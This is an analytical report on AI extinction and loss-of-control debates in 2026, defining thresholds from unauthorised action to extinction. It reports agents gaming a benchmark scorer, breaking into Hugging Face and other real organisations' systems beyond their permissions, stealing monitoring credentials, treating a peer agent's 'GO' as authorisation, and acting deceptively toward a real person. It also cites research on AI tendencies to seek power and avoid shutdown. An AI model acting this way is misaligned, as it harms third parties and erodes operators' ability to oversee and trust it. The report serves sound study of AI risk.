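# Is AI close to escaping human control, or too brittle and too dependent on people to threaten extinction?

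## The two positions in the dispute

The debate over extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether AI systems could cause the death of every human being, and how soon. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, traces the worry to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In the autumn of 2026, people who build the leading systems began telling the general public that extinction could come within ten years, or even by 2030. Some psychologists, science writers and computer scientists answered that the danger was exaggerated or lay elsewhere.

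### What the systems are

Most of the argument concerns language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then they test the result. Much of the dispute is about what a model might do in a situation nobody has tested.

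An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. It may run code, send email, or start other agents to do parts of the job. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes programmers who now supervise groups of agents instead of writing code themselves. A superintelligence would be a system that easily outthinks people across a wide range of mental tasks. The word has no exact definition, but the people who warn of it mean a future system. They expect it to arise from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems research and build better AI systems, which then do the next round faster. Alignment is the attempt to make a system do what its makers intend.

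### The warnings

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Coxon was describing what his colleagues think could happen, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will. Veiga also attributes to Coxon his own estimate of a 10% chance within ten years, though other accounts attribute that figure to Evan Hubinger.

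Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, that he personally put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that someone else's figure of 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Axios reports that his own earlier range was 10% to 20%, with no timeframe.

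Three days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the nearest date of all. He said the industry should slow down and warned that, without more work on safeguards, agents acting together as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months, as Veiga reports. His warning followed a summer in which several companies' agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Seizing the internet is not the same as killing everyone, however, and neither man predicted that Hubinger's outcome would happen by Amodei's date. In 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction either.

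Elon Musk has put the chance of extinction as high as 20%. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who became the most active defender of the warnings in print, has put it between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is close to certain if anybody builds superhuman AI with present methods.

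Few of these people set out a complete argument in a social-media post. Put together from their statements, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing stops machine ability at the human level.
2. AI systems that improve AI could compress years of research into weeks, so superintelligence may arrive within ten years and perhaps by 2030.
3. Nobody has an alignment method that would hold for a system able to hide its conduct, break into computers and bargain with people.
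4. Companies will build such a system anyway, because each fears that a rival will get there first.
5. People would then lose control of it permanently.
6. A superintelligence outside human control would have the means to kill everyone and some reason to do so.
7. So extinction within about ten years is likely enough to demand action now.

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) identifies the claims about ability, speed, alignment and rivalry as the common core of the warnings. The next step in the argument is permanent loss of control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, wrote that he expects this if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". He added that "most people could die" in that case, which is short of extinction.

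The claim about means and motive gets the least support in these statements. Hinton listed engineered viruses, cyberattacks and chaos caused "just by talking to people", and said there were countless other ways AI could get rid of humanity "if it wanted to". His argument therefore depends on AI having a motive. The usual argument for one is that people may stand in the way of whatever goal a system pursues, or may try to switch it off. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports research in which AI systems already show tendencies to seek power, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such tendencies give a system a reason to resist its operators, but killing everybody is a much larger undertaking and needs a further argument.

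The most concrete account is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author. Pinker quotes its darker ending, in which a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. The machines have their own industry before they kill people, so *AI 2027* evidently does not assume that an AI could do without human labour as soon as it became superintelligent.

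### The replies

People reject these warnings for different reasons, and not all of the best-known critics base their case on the limits of current AI.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate and stood by the claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". He began with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that consumes human bodies as raw material to make more paperclips. One of his arguments is that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that runs from animals through clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

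Pinker also repeats an old argument of his, that the scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. An editor introducing his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him attributing despots to natural selection in one species of primate, with no reason to expect the same of intelligent systems in general. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must be ambitious. It is a weaker reply to the instrumental argument, because a system without any primate psychology could still resist shutdown if shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

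Pinker also objects to how people worried about AI reason. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused them of starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding "one dubious assumption after another". The seven steps above are open to that charge, because a conclusion that needs all of them is less probable than the weakest one. Arguments for safety also have steps, so their conclusions become less probable in the same way.

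Pinker has argued before from AI's brittleness, the tendency of a capable system to fail on long, unfamiliar or slightly changed tasks. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recalls that in 2023 Pinker pointed to chatbots that could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. In 2022, in a debate that Pinker joined, the critic Gary Marcus had pointed out that early models failed to add one trophy to two, a sum that GPT-4 could do.

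Alexander replies that each generation of AI has been better than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect improvement to stop just short of human level. Against the claim that intelligence is no single thing, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. Together these points make it hard to argue that AI will always remain less capable than people, but they do not show when it will catch up. Pinker's remark about experiments also still applies, because even a more intelligent system would need measurements, which in much of biology and engineering require laboratories and time.

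In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the real counter-argument is about framing, and he refuses to argue over the numbers. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off the panic when Bostrom and Hawking had voiced the same fears years earlier, and he objects that journalists took the builders' word because they were the builders. He says the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose special genius makes their creations dangerous, and has presented technical advance as almost a law of nature. Others go further and suspect marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market flotation. Ball gives a reason to ask for evidence beyond the insiders' word, but no reason to think they are wrong, and Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

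Zack Korman argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that fear of AI doom does harm. He says an OpenAI agent's breach of a US Medicare portal shows that the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstructed LeCun's argument from a long interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. In their account, he argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, so developers can correct faults as they appear, and that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough so far. He also argues that new techniques spread through the industry too fast for any one actor to keep a decisive lead, and that people will have their own AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, as spam filters block junk mail.

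That leaves the argument from physical dependence, an AI's need for electricity, cooling, chips, repairs and the people who supply them. The Los Angeles Times credits it to unnamed optimists, who say that even the strongest future AI would require humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to crack down on. Joined to brittleness and spelled out, it becomes an argument about extinction in particular:

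1. An AI system cannot sustain itself without infrastructure that people run.
2. AI will become superintelligent before it becomes robust, that is, before AI and machines can keep themselves going without human help.
3. So an AI that brought down human civilisation in that interval would also bring down what keeps it running.
4. After the collapse the AI would die out, while some humans would survive.
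5. So extinction does not follow from superintelligence alone, even if superintelligence comes soon.

This chain of reasoning is compatible with superintelligence being near, and even with it wrecking civilisation. Its conclusion is only that some people would survive, which is consistent with Christiano's fear that most people could die. It also depends on the collapse coming while the AI still needs people, whereas the AI in *AI 2027* waits to act until it no longer needs them.

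### Where they part company

Koçak and colleagues tried to find out what such people disagree about. They took episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and had language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. Two models worked separately and a third settled the result. Each premise was classified as a definition, a claim about current or past facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. This produced 209 conclusions about extinction risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and judged the conclusions incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

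Root disagreements within those pairs are the ones that do not depend on any other and whose settlement would resolve the rest. On average, 40.1% of them were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values. Factual claims made up 38.6% of the premises, so the guests mostly accepted each other's facts and disagreed about what will happen and what causes it. The mechanisms each side cited most often fit this pattern. Fourteen pessimistic arguments, from 12 speakers, relied on a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals with no place for humans. On the other side, ten arguments, from ten speakers, relied on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and six relied on the claim that an AI would lack the drives to do such harm because it was designed by engineers and did not evolve.

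Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. His disagreement with LeCun stems from different views on whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. They also disagree about whether the long record of successful countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

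The percentages cover the whole debate about extinction, with no limit on date, so a disagreement about the distant future counts as much as one about 2030. The interviews all predate the events of summer and autumn 2026. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but the models sorted the disagreements into kinds. Still, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months found much the same thing: they disagreed more about causal models and forecasts than about moral values.

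### What each side grants

The people giving the warnings concede that present AI is limited. Hubinger says that today's chatbots carry a low risk of extinction and that he fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, shares these worries, found early signs of some relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Alexander agrees that AI is still worse than people at some things and that progress will level off eventually. Hinton, like LeCun, has called estimates of the probability of extinction gut feelings.

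Pinker accepts that the dangers of AI are real. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his letter. He takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and agents without adequate constraints, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Hinton also lists biological weapons and cyberattacks among the ways an AI could kill people.

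## Decide which event is said to be near

People who argue about AI "doom" often have different events in mind. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article lists Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% alongside Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. But Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", which people might survive, so averaging it with an estimate of extinction makes little sense.

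A claim needs a date as well as an event before any evidence can count for or against it. After Coxon's resignation, Gary Marcus wrote "I happen to disagree with him around timing" and accused him of exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. But Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus found Coxon's picture of the thinking inside the two companies plausible. Calling Marcus a sceptic would obscure that he mainly disagrees about timing.

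### Five thresholds

Most of the claims in this debate concern one of five events.

| Threshold | Definition | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | An AI does something its operators did not permit, and they can still stop it | Logs show a forbidden action, and the activity ends when the operators end the run |
| Loss of control | An AI acts against its operators' wishes and nobody can promptly stop it or undo the result | Operators cut off access and the activity continues elsewhere, or the damage outlasts their attempts to repair it |
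| Takeover | AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot win it back | AI systems block the orders of governments and companies, and repeated attempts to restore human authority fail |
| Self-sufficiency | AI and machines can maintain and reproduce themselves with no human labour | Mines, chip plants, power stations and repair shops run and replace themselves with no human worker anywhere in the chain |
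| Extinction | No human being is left alive | Nobody would be there to observe it; a late warning would be deaths spreading to even the most isolated populations |

The border between unauthorised action and loss of control depends on the word "promptly", which has no agreed definition in hours. Suppose an operator could end a run in one minute but takes a week to find out that the agent is doing something unauthorised. During that week nobody can stop the agent, because nobody knows they need to. It seems sensible to count the time needed to notice the problem as part of the time needed to stop it. Bad monitoring can then turn an unauthorised action into a loss of control, even if the AI is no cleverer.

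Self-sufficiency is a demanding condition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. The paper lists them as targets for anyone trying to contain a rogue system, but they also work as a test of self-sufficiency, since the machines would have to keep all five going without people. An AI that broke into a power company's computers would fail this test because it would still depend on the company's engineers.

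### How published definitions draw the lines

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. Unlike that wording, the 2026 report's definition clearly includes an event that people could end, but only with terrible losses.

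Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from the ordinary misbehaviour of present systems. They say it requires an AI able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They judged in February 2026, before the summer's break-ins, that the systems of the time fell short.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower bar, describing loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote a loss-of-control "playbook" for the testing organisation Apollo Research, say this definition arguably covers things that have already happened, such as a model cheating on a test or a coding system wiping a company's production database although its instructions forbade any changes. Neither would count under the international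 report's definition, so people who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether anyone lost control.

The playbook proposes three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and Stix and colleagues equate it with human extinction. They derived these degrees from a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Twelve were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.

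The scheme improves on talking about control as all or nothing, but it has some awkward features. The degrees are supposed to reflect both severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph does not distinguish a brief disaster from a lasting one of the same cost. The cheapest of the twelve scenarios came to $30 billion, which leaves the Deviation band empty, though one would expect a break-in that operators stop to fall there. Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the scheme has no obvious place for a takeover that people survive. When a writer says "strict loss of control" is possible, it helps to check whether they mean an AI nobody can switch off or the death of everybody.

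Gruetzemacher splits the international report's definition in two. Where regaining control would be extremely costly, he wants plans for containing the AI and removing the threat. Where it would be impossible, he says only preparation beforehand can help. He adds that even the impossible cases will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. These cases are close to what the table calls takeover, but the two can differ. Rogue software that nobody could ever clear from the world's computers would be permanently out of control, yet it might have no power over any government.

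*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses a graded scale. At Level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures do not work and harm occurs at scale. Even Level 5 does not require human extinction or an AI that governs anything. The institute also expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would make it hard to say exactly when it happened.

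*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humans can then lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if malfunctioning systems disrupt the food supply. Control also varies with who has it and at what level, so a company might lose control of its agent while the national government keeps control of the country. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, so the definition is too broad to show when a new threshold has been crossed. It is still worth distinguishing control of an AI from control of the things people care about, because losing the first does not by itself mean losing the second.

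The definitions so far mostly concern how trouble begins. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, concentrate on how it might end, and they separate three endpoints:

1. Human extinction, in which no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
2. Irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
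3. Permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of getting it back.

Extinction is the same event in both schemes. Permanent disempowerment is close to takeover but broader, since no AI has to seize anything. People could hand over decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, until they had no working way to take any back, and they might be numerous and prosperous throughout.

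None of the five thresholds covers irreversible collapse. According to the argument from physical dependence, an AI that wrecked civilisation too early would perish while some humans survived. If so, that route would not lead to extinction, but the survivors might still be unable to rebuild.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption does not imply collapse, and that collapse does not imply extinction. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and some people might, because they live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. An argument that a catastrophe would cause extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. A claim that collapse would be irreversible also needs its own evidence, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years might do so after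 a hundred.

### What follows from what

None of the five thresholds guarantees the next, and several can be crossed out of order.

An unauthorised action can end when an engineer notices it. A loss of control can take weeks and a lot of money to fix without giving the AI lasting power over anyone. Loss of control can also begin without an AI breaking a rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

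Takeover does not require self-sufficiency. Human rulers do not repair their own power stations, and an AI might likewise hold power through people who keep working for it. Takeover and self-sufficiency are different events, whether or not this could happen in practice. A fully automated economy could also be self-sufficient while people still gave the orders, so self-sufficiency would not show that people had lost control.

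Extinction would not require an AI to take over or to survive without people if the cause were human misuse, an accident, or an AI indifferent to its own survival. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay sceptical of extinction forecasts, points out that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. An obedient system could help someone release a pathogen without crossing any earlier threshold. An accident might kill people without any AI having planned to rule them.

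The case of the indifferent AI most weakens the argument from physical dependence. An AI that needs people to keep running has a reason to keep them alive only if continuing to run matters to its goal. Otherwise, its dependence doesn't protect them, because it would stop running only after they were dead. This reasoning doesn't settle the much harder question of whether any of these routes could kill every human.

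### What can be true together

Loss of control could be near even if extinction is not, because the first does not guarantee the second and years could pass between them. Someone who expects AI agents to escape their operators' control by 2028 need not expect humanity to end by 2030.

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, gave an answer of this kind in WIRED in 2026, calling extinction implausible but catastrophe imaginable. Depending on which claim is quoted, he can sound like a critic of the warnings or like one of the people giving them. The two claims are consistent because they are about different events. They leave open which catastrophe he means and by when it might happen.

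However, a person who holds both views has to think that extinction is unlikely to follow quickly from a loss of control. Suppose someone gives loss of control by the end of 2030 a 60% chance and extinction by then a 1% chance (both numbers are made up for illustration). The chance of extinction by that date, given a loss of control, is then at most 1 in 60, even if extinction could happen only through a loss of control. That low figure may well be right, but it needs a reason, such as AI's physical dependence on people or the difficulty of killing everyone within a few years.

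Sienicki and Sienicki use the same structure for their three endpoints. The risk of reaching an endpoint through a catastrophe is *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale, AI-mediated catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once it has happened. They add a separate term for endpoints that arrive without such a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. If two people agree about *p* but differ widely on *Q*, more evidence about break-ins will not bring them much closer.

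The most important remaining disagreement is whether losing control of AI soon would make extinction likely later. Alexander expects AI to keep improving until it passes human intelligence. If he is right, and nobody finds a better way to control these systems, an early loss of control is a bad sign, because methods that failed to control a weaker system will probably fail on a stronger one.

Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* reports an interview in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a sharper version of this worry. Before people lose control of AI, he says, they pass a point that is harder to see, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to say that point has passed. If they are right, the near and later events are closely connected, because the work that would keep a first loss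 of control from becoming a worse one will not be ready.

An early failure could also make the later outcome less likely. Yann LeCun expects faults to appear gradually and developers to correct them. Russell recounts that the chief executive of a leading AI company expects governments to step in only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regards that as the best case, because the alternative is a bigger and perhaps irreversible disaster. This view assumes that governments would draw the right lesson and have time to act on it. A loss of control could therefore raise or lower the risk of extinction, and the reconciling thesis is compatible with either.

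### Sorting six quotations

The distinctions are easiest to see in statements people have made. Coxon's and Hubinger's words below appear in the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), which is also the source of the denial in the third row. The incident in the first row is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

| Speaker | Words | Threshold | Date |
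|---|---|---|---|
| Gardels, on an OpenAI model | "went rogue by its own reasoning" | Unauthorised action, at least | July 2026, already past |
| Bengio and colleagues, on AI capabilities | "not at levels that would enable loss of control" | Loss of control, denied | February 2026 |
| Los Angeles Times, on AI bots | "still under their handlers' control" | Loss of control, denied | September 2026 |
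| Russell | "we no longer have a say in what happens" | Takeover | None given |
| Coxon, on what AI's builders believe | "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Extinction | By about 2030 |
| Hubinger, at more than 10% | "kill all humans ... within the next decade" | Extinction | By 2036 |

Several of these claims only appear to contradict each other. Hubinger's estimate covers a period that runs six years past the end of 2030, so a person can accept it in full and still reject the claim that extinction is near. The February judgement by Bengio and colleagues does not contradict a claim about July, because both the systems and the evidence had changed by then.

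Russell calls the event in his row a "loss-of-control transition", but it fits the definition of takeover better, because the AI achieves its objectives whatever people want and leaves them no say. According to the headline of Gardels's article, AI has entered this transition, and Gardels writes that in Russell's view AI has now crossed the threshold. But in the words Gardels quotes, Russell speaks of the transition as still to come. Russell's acquaintances think the earlier point, about time running out, has already happened.

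The first and third rows do conflict. The *Los Angeles Times* column says that the bots did not run wild by themselves, and that their handlers encouraged the behaviour and had "taken their eyes off the ball". But if the handlers weren't watching, they couldn't have stopped the bots promptly, which weakens the claim that they were in control. The column's argument about extinction is stronger. It draws on work by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, who examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate, and found that all three threats would require human action. That finding is evidence about whether AI could kill everyone alone, but it has little bearing on whether operators controlled their agents in July.

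Nobody in the table mentions self-sufficiency. That is surprising, since so much of the case against near-term extinction depends on it.

### Two common errors

One error is to treat a break-out as evidence of extinction. Gardels moves from the Hugging Face break-in to a range of scenarios, the most extreme of which is human extinction, and then asks why companies would risk it when they know they are losing control. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* is more cautious and calls fears of extinction speculative, but it too describes the break-in as a "glimpse" of AI's potential to eliminate humanity.

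In a test, hundreds of agents coordinated to exploit security gaps in pursuit of a goal. This is good evidence that agents will do things their operators have not permitted, and it bears on whether operators can stop them in time. It should slightly raise one's estimate of the risk of extinction, since an AI takeover would be less plausible if AI never escaped control. But the test doesn't show most of what extinction would require, including a means of killing everyone and a reason to do it. Big Technology does ask what could happen once AI has access to robots, which concerns one of those missing requirements.

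The opposite error is to treat the absence of robots as evidence of control. The optimists in the previous section make this error when they say that an AI that needs humans to build things would be easy to crack down on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no robots. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-copying, and none requires a robot. The absence of robots is good evidence that AI is not self-sufficient, but very weak evidence that an operator can stop a program that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

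Because an AI depends on physical infrastructure, people can, as a last resort, shut down the networks and power stations it runs on. Gruetzemacher includes this among his most severe containment measures and expects it to cause catastrophic collateral damage. If people had to cut power to their own hospitals to stop an AI, they would already have lost control in the sense that matters here, even though they could still stop it.

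## Check whether control over AI systems is already being lost

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into real computer systems that their operators had not meant them to touch. Whether any of these episodes was a loss of control depends on details that are easy to skip in a headline. Four questions bring out most of them:

1. Had the operators forbidden the action? An agent that attacks a company on its owner's orders is under its owner's control, however much harm it does.
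2. Did the action reach real systems? Testers often build imitation networks, where a break-in hurts nobody.
3. How long did it last before anyone noticed?
4. Who stopped it, and how? It is good evidence of control if an engineer saw the problem and ended the run. It is much weaker evidence if the run happened to reach its limit.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had left off safeguards that its public products have, to measure what the models could do. The agents were not allowed to use the internet freely or communicate with each other.

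Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

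The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but their messages show they were concerned that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't improve any agent's score.

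Nobody had permitted any of this, and the agents often acknowledged this in their recorded reasoning. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Another paused over the same worry until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A small minority of agents declined to take part, objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

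The attack reached real systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report, which says that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets with apparent links to the test. The agents also attacked OpenAI itself, reading 956 stored secrets and gaining administrator access to a research cluster. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. This is arguably more worrying for human control than anything that happened at Hugging Face, because an agent that can interfere with monitoring can delay its own discovery.

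OpenAI had chances to notice much earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team observed both the messaging and some forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal service. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day. The people who handled the outage did not know about the message board that their colleagues had seen in May.

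The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that the company had detected and responded to itself. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Accounts differ on how they made the connection. OpenAI credits its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave to security professionals, reports that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they were already gone. California's lawsuit against OpenAI says that OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face told it. In all three accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the operator, did.

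Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it had died down before OpenAI knew of it. Wijk and colleagues say activity dropped because many of the runs, including those of the agents coordinating the attack, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and because the break-in was not yielding anything useful about the scorer. OpenAI began ending the remaining runs on 19 July, when agents were already inside its own cluster.

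### Anthropic, the British tests, Medicare and the September run

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found that six were affected, or about one in 23,500.

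The rate is low, but detection took a long time. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident dates from April, and that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and told the victims on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. So both the operator and the victim could miss an intrusion for roughly three months.

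It is less clear in what sense the models did something forbidden. Their task was to break into imitation systems, and Anthropic says they wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Anthropic had not permitted a real break-in, but mistaking a real company for a practice target is a different fault from knowingly taking an unauthorised action. Labelling targets better is more likely to fix the first fault than the second.

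The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of 122 runs, that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, the institute says the attempts failed, that it knows of no real-world harm, and that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

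Eight per cent of runs is a far higher rate than Anthropic's, but the conditions were also far more permissive. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, so they did not break out of anything, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute still called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 the clearest example it had seen of an agent behaving in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically instructed to. A second outside tester reported cases on the same day, and some of the attempts in the two sets of findings succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

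In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had bypassed controls on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files, with no sign of patient records among them. California's lawsuit describes agents getting into government databases that store sensitive health information, which sounds much worse. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an intruder can get into a database without opening every record in it.

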